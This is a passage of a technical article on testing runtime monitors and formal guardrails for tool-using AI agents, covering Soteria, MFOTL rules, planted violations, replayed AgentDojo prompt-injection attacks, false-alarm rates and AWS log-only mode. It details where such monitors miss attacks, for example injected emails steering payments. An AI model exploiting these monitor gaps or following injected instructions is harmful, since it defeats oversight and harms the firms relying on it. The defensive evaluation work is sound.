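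Soteria still needs its monitor because it accepts a partly verified plan if the agent can't produce a fully verified one within eight retries. The monitor checks each call against the rules. It also checks each tool's result against the contract assumed in the proof, and stops the run if the result violates it. ModelPlex applies the same idea to brakes rather than tools.

The monitor reduced violations to zero on the 50 airline tasks. The full comparison also includes success rates, and a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule.

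| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

On its own, proving the plan raised the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. The experiment didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much the proof adds once a monitor is in place. The reusable parts made verification easier, with 65 of 68 plans passing, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

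The complete system did better than four alternatives on all three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 88.0 percent of the airline tasks and 90.4 percent of the retail tasks, while the best alternatives reached 56.0 and 46.5 percent. Part of its lead comes from not counting runs that break a rule. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30.2 percent of the tasks on the third benchmark, Toolathlon, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all without breaking a rule. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so a firm using Soteria on new work can expect a less complete rule set at first.

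Planning raises the cost of a conversation because the agent makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents on average, compared with 3.1 cents without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cut the cost with Opus from 97 to 43 cents.

### Getting the analysis back

Soteria's proofs cover sequences of calls, which Cedar's analysis can't cover for Dogwood. But each proof covers only one plan, and Soteria rejects plans with loops so that every path is finite. A rule set, however, has to cover every sequence the agent might try, of any length.

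Model checking, which explores every state a model can reach, could compare an old and a new set of simple temporal rules. If the rules use only true-or-false facts, their monitors are automata with finitely many states. A model checker can run the automata for both sets side by side and search for a sequence that only the new set allows. The search always ends, although the automata can be very large.

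Dogwood's rules also refer to payees, amounts and times, so a monitor's table can grow without limit and the monitor has infinitely many possible states. No algorithm can decide every question in first-order logic, so none can for full MFOTL, which contains it. Dogwood uses only a subset of MFOTL, which may be easier, but an engineer probably can't count on a complete answer there either.

One way around this is to limit the length of the session. The engineer unfolds the rules over, say, 20 events and lets the solver choose the payees, amounts and times. This would have exposed the faulty cap that sums completed transfers, because three requests of 2,000 dollars are enough to get past it. The model must allow requests to overlap, though, because the faulty rule passes if each transfer finishes before the next begins. A pass also doesn't rule out violations in sessions longer than 20 events.

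Induction removes the limit on length. The engineer shows that a property holds at the start of a session and that no permitted call can break it. For the faulty cap, let r be the total requested so far and c the total completed. The solver looks for a permitted transfer that takes r over the limit:

r ≤ 5000

c + amount ≤ 5000

r + amount > 5000

The solver can return r = 4,000, c = 0 and amount = 2,000, which describes the third simultaneous transfer. If the engineer corrects the rule by replacing c with r, the second and third lines contradict each other. Since r starts at zero, R3 then holds in sessions of any length.

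This proof was easy because R3 itself was the right property to carry from one event to the next. Often the property being proved is too weak for that, and somebody has to find a stronger one. If the chosen property is still too weak, the solver returns a starting state that no real session can reach, and the engineer has to recognise the false alarm. Language models can probably propose suitable properties, and the solver would reject wrong ones.

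Some questions take less work to check. Dogwood passes the result of each temporal condition to Cedar as a field, so an engineer could have a solver treat that field as an unknown. If the rules refuse transfers above 2,500 dollars whatever the field contains, R1 holds for every history. AWS's quotas allow at most 75 temporal operators per engine, which keeps the number of unknowns moderate. But the solver's input wouldn't include how the fields are related. The solver might report a violation in which the manager approved a payment within the past hour but not within the past day, and the engineer would have to add the missing fact by hand.

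## Measuring whether the checks work

A monitor can fail by missing a run that breaks a rule or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs on which a check raises an alarm, and the benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it does. A tester needs both numbers because a monitor that raises an alarm on every run has a perfect detection rate.

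### Planting violations

The cheapest test needs no recorded attacks. An engineer takes a trace with a known verdict, changes one thing and checks that the monitor responds correctly. Here the starting trace has an approval of 2,000 dollars for Acme at 09:00 and the matching transfer at 09:20:

| Change to the trace | Correct verdict on R2 |
|---|---|
| Move the transfer to 10:01 | broken |
| Change the payee in the approval to Birch | broken |
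| Put the transfer before the approval | broken |
| Add an unrelated lookup between the two events | kept |
| Record the approval twice | kept |

Kekatos and colleagues applied six kinds of change like these to traces they had written themselves, and MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 tests. They note that this confirms only that operators such as "once within" work as defined, not that the rules catch attacks. The correct verdict after a change also depends on the rule. A repeated approval must not affect R2, but a second identical transfer must raise the total in R3. A monitor that drops duplicate rows therefore fails the R3 test.

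The engineer should also test an enforcement point with a forbidden call followed by a permitted one. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor for the rule "no unapproved request, ever". After an unapproved request, the monitor correctly stays in its "broken" state even if the request was blocked, because the attempt still happened. If the gateway blocks whenever the monitor reports "broken", it will refuse every later request, including approved ones.

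Engineers can plant faults in rule sets as well as in traces. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) presents 832 small sets of clinical rules, of which 612 violate a stated safety property. One such property is that a patient's documented social need must stay open until somebody resolves it. The correct answer for each set comes from trying every input or visiting every reachable state, so it doesn't depend on a solver.

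| Method | Violations found (of 612) | Wrong verdicts (of 832) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 17 | 30.2 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 43 | 0.004 s |

Random tests miss violations that need many conditions at once. If a fault needs three conditions and each holds independently in one out of ten random requests, 1,000 requests have about a 63 percent chance of exposing it. If it needs six, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

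Every rule set in the collection is small enough to check exhaustively, so Z3's perfect score mainly shows that the translation into Z3's language was correct. That is still worth testing, because at one point the verifier reported a solver timeout as "holds". The researchers noticed the error, which would otherwise have looked like a proof, because the verdict contradicted the known answer.

### Comparing independent engines

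An engineer can also run the same policy on several engines and look for differences in the results. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents one policy written in three languages. The policy covers four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law: consent, use only for declared purposes, collection of no more data than necessary, and no disclosure after a request for erasure. The Python version enforces the policy while the agent runs. The second version is in Rego, a language for access policies, and an auditor can apply it to a stored trace. The third is in MFOTL and runs on MonPoly.

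The Python version and MonPoly reported the same violations at the same events on all 400 generated traces. The Python and Rego versions agreed on 720 of 720. Ferrando tested a monitor against an independent evaluator on all 1,554 short traces and found no mismatch in 5,910 verdicts. Those totals are consistent with testing every sequence of one to four events drawn from six kinds. Short traces are useful to test because some errors, such as a wrong value for "previously" at the first event, appear almost immediately.

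This kind of agreement is good evidence that the engines implement the same policy, but not that the policy is right. If the payments firm wrote the original R2 in all three languages, all three engines would allow the second payment to Harbor Printing.

The three versions by Kahani and colleagues also share one interpretation of the law. The researchers separately gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 violations that had occurred without the monitor. Its judgments matched their own test of attack success in 88 percent of cases overall, but in only 71 percent of cases about consent. They attribute the lower agreement to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel requires consent, which adding more engines cannot resolve.

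All three versions also read the same events. A program called an extractor labels each message and tool call with the kinds of personal data it contains, so a labeling error affects all three equally. With perfect labels, the monitor stopped every attack and raised no false alarms. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10 percent of the labels, the monitor missed up to 12 percent of the attacks in a category, and when they removed half, it missed up to 60 percent. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10 percent caused false alarms on up to 16 percent of harmless conversations.

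According to Ferrando, the recorder may leave out information only if the monitor can still distinguish runs that need different verdicts. For R2, a record without payees fails this condition. Before comparing engines, testers can look for pairs of runs that need different verdicts but have become indistinguishable in the record.

Kahani and colleagues also switched off one rule at a time to see whether each mattered. Without the consent rule, all the consent attacks on a shopping agent and a banking agent succeeded. Removing it from a medical agent changed nothing, because other rules blocked the same calls. Overlap can be useful, but a tester can't tell from this result whether the consent rule works on the medical agent.

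### Replaying recorded attacks

Planted violations test whether a monitor applies its rules correctly. To test whether the rules catch attacks, Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs recorded by other researchers. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device.

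| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

R-Judge is a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Most of its unsafe records are harmful because of their content, such as a privacy leak or dangerous advice, and a rule about kinds of action can't detect that. Such rules have a similar limit on STAC, where about 29 percent of cases depend on the meaning of text.

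In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, it came only at that call, which is still early enough for a gateway to block the call. The early alarms may be less useful than they seem, because some could be about a risky action the user had asked for.

The averages hide large differences between AgentDojo's four sets of tasks:

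| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

On the banking tasks, the rules flag almost everything. An agent that pays bills moves money whether or not an attacker is involved, so the kind of action is weak evidence of whether it is harmful.

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. They therefore narrowed the rule about moving money so that it flags a run only if the payee is not already known from account data. On its own, the general rule flagged 79.2 percent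 of successful banking attacks and 44.0 percent of harmless runs. The narrower rule flagged 70.0 percent of the attacks and 24.0 percent of the harmless runs. On office tasks, a similar rule about email recipients lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 15.2 to 10.9 percent and the share of attacks detected from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

The banking improvement for GPT-4o is based on only 25 harmless runs, of which the general rule flagged 11 and the narrower rule flagged 6. This 20-point drop is unusually large, since the median drop across 22 models was 8 percentage points. The researchers also pooled 700 harmless banking runs and found that the narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none, which they report as highly significant. But the narrower rule can fire only where the general one does, so it could never have added an alarm. The size of the reduction, about 11 percentage points,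 is more informative than the significance test.

A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task, or it might have given up. So the benign firing rate is only a rough guide to how much useful work a monitor would prevent.

### Approvals that nobody could give

The general rules were meant to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones, but Kekatos and colleagues found that most of the recorded runs lack the information this requires. Approval events appear in six STAC chains, two R-Judge records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs. None of the three collections has real timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule like R2, which has a one-hour limit.

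Without approvals, "once approved(a)" is always false, and the rule

always, for every a: risky(a) → once approved(a)

becomes "always, no risky action". A list of forbidden verbs would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo. The 70.1 percent therefore measures how well the monitor recognises risky kinds of action, and says almost nothing about temporal logic. The rule about known payees is a better test, because its verdict depends on what the agent had looked up earlier.

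The approvals are missing from the AgentDojo logs because no user is present to give them. Every run has a single user message, which sets the task at the start, and the agent then works alone. To see whether approvals are missing from agent records in general, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order or booking.

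| Collection | User messages per run | Runs with permission given before the action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

The τ-bench figure comes from searching the customers' messages for wording that grants permission, because τ-bench has no approval tool either. A rule requiring approval could use that wording to pass some runs, but it would still flag many others. The agent changes data in 88.7 percent of the runs, and in about 36 percent it does so without any permission that the search recognised. Some of those are probably real violations, and in others the customer may have agreed in words the search missed.

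τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't supply a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### When harmful runs are rare

In a test collection, attacks are common. In an accounts office, they may be very rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful and the five general rules perform as they did on AgentDojo:

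true alarms: 10 × 0.701 ≈ 7

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.293 ≈ 2,927

About one alarm in 420 is real. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the firm spends about 98 hours to find seven attacks. The other three attacks raise no alarm. The banking figures for the narrower payee rule still give seven true alarms, with about 2,400 false ones. Even VIGIL, which flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs in its own test, would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

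For half of the alarms to be real, the check would have to raise an alarm on only about 0.07 percent of harmless runs. A test on 123 harmless runs can't establish a rate that low. Even with no alarms in the test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 percent, or about 240 false alarms in 10,000 runs. An engineer would need roughly 4,300 consecutive harmless runs without an alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.07 percent.

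This calculation matters most for rules that treat a kind of action as a sign of an attack. It matters less for R3, because the firm wants to cap every session's payments at 5,000 dollars, whoever is behind them. A monitor that stops a harmless transfer because it would exceed the cap has applied the rule correctly. If the firm decides that the cap is too low, the problem is with the requirement rather than the monitor.

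### Trying a rule on live traffic

The firm can run a rule in log-only mode to find out how often it will fire on the firm's own invoices, which cannot be learned from any public collection. In *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, AWS recommends doing this before enforcing the rule, to avoid unintended refusals.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes three counts that the service reports. "Matches" are requests on which the new rule fired. "Decision flips" are requests whose outcome would have changed if the rule had been enforced. The third count covers requests that were not fully evaluated. A rule can match often without flipping any decisions, for example if it forbids calls that another rule already blocks. AWS treats a long run of zero flips as the signal that a rule is safe to enforce.

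Zero flips can also mean that the rule doesn't work, for example because it names a tool the agent doesn't have. The engineer should send a request that breaks the rule, such as a transfer of 2,501 dollars to a test account, and confirm that the count rises. Incomplete evaluations may also miss flips, so a count of zero is less reassuring when many evaluations are incomplete.

Testing several new rules at once can hide a problem, because the service compares each log-only rule with the enforced rules and ignores the other log-only ones. Suppose the firm tests a permission for a new tool, `pay_invoice`, and a prohibition on using it for more than 1,000 dollars. While the permission is log-only, the gateway refuses every call to `pay_invoice`, so the prohibition changes no decisions. Once the firm enforces both rules, the prohibition starts to block payments. The firm should enforce the permission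 first only if it can accept payments of any size in the meantime. Otherwise, it should test both rules together on a separate gateway.

Log-only mode also helps in choosing a threshold when a rule depends on a classifier. AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, then having someone label a sample of requests from the high, middle and low score ranges. The firm can then count how many harmful requests each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would stop.

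### Generating tests from a manual

Writing good tests by hand takes time, especially for a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates them with a language model. For part of a manual, the model writes a concrete task and the checks that a compliant run must pass. Separately, it writes a "world model", which lists what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. To look for mistakes, the solver Z3 then searches for a run of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but violates the world model.

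One task is to supply an employee with a computer monitor that is in stock. The first version of the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and to assign a warehouse picker, but said nothing about order. Z3 returned this run:

1. Assign a warehouse picker.
2. Look up the inventory.

The run passes the checks because both calls are present, but the world model requires the lookup to come first. A language model examined the conflict and added the missing condition on order. Z3 also searches for runs that the world model allows and only one check rejects, because that check may be too strict.

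In MANTRA's language, the ordering condition "after" means that if a call occurs, it must come after another one, so an agent that never makes the call passes. "Follows" requires both calls to occur. If a test uses "after" where the manual requires an action, an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

Of 703 tests generated in six domains, 285 passed both Z3's checks and a review by hand. The longest manual had 16,644 words and came with 148 tools. The review removed some faults that Z3 couldn't detect. Some checks required city names where the booking tool expected airport codes. Another check accepted only cookies for a patient who needed sugary food, although the manual listed several alternatives elsewhere.

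Anand and colleagues report no case in which the model made the same mistake in the checks and in the world model, but the cookie test suggests how this could happen. The model wrote both the checks and the world model from the same excerpt, which left out the list of alternatives, so comparing them couldn't reveal the omission. Because of the 16-call limit, a conflict in a longer run can also go unnoticed.

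The finished tests don't need a language model for grading, so the same run always gets the same result. Anand and colleagues used them on six models, most small, and recorded 10,895 failed checks. The agent had skipped a required call, often a lookup, in 76 percent of these failures, and had made the right calls in the wrong order in only 2 percent. This suggests that the payments firm is more likely to see a transfer with no approval than one approved too late, though the planted tests should include both.

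### Recognising common failures

A wrong check often looks like a working one because both produce verdicts without an error message. The table lists signs that a check is wrong.

| Failure | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Independent engines agree, but the rule's owner objects to a run that passed or a call that the monitor blocked | Under the original R2, one approval covers two payments to Harbor Printing |
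| Missing event | The monitor reports a missing approval or receipt that another party's records contain, or its total is lower than the bank's | AgentDojo contains no approvals, so every risky action looks unapproved |
| Mislabelled event | Results for one group of tools differ sharply from the rest, or change when somebody labels the tools by hand | Kekatos and colleagues mistook Slack tools for approvals; correcting this raised detection on Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent |
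| Solver timeout | The solver answers "unknown", or the program around it reports "holds" for a planted violation just as the time limit expires | The verifier in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* briefly counted timeouts as proofs |
| Rule that never applies | The rule stays silent even on a planted violation, or its condition is false in every recorded run | The rule about disabling protections never fired on AgentDojo, which has no tools for doing so |
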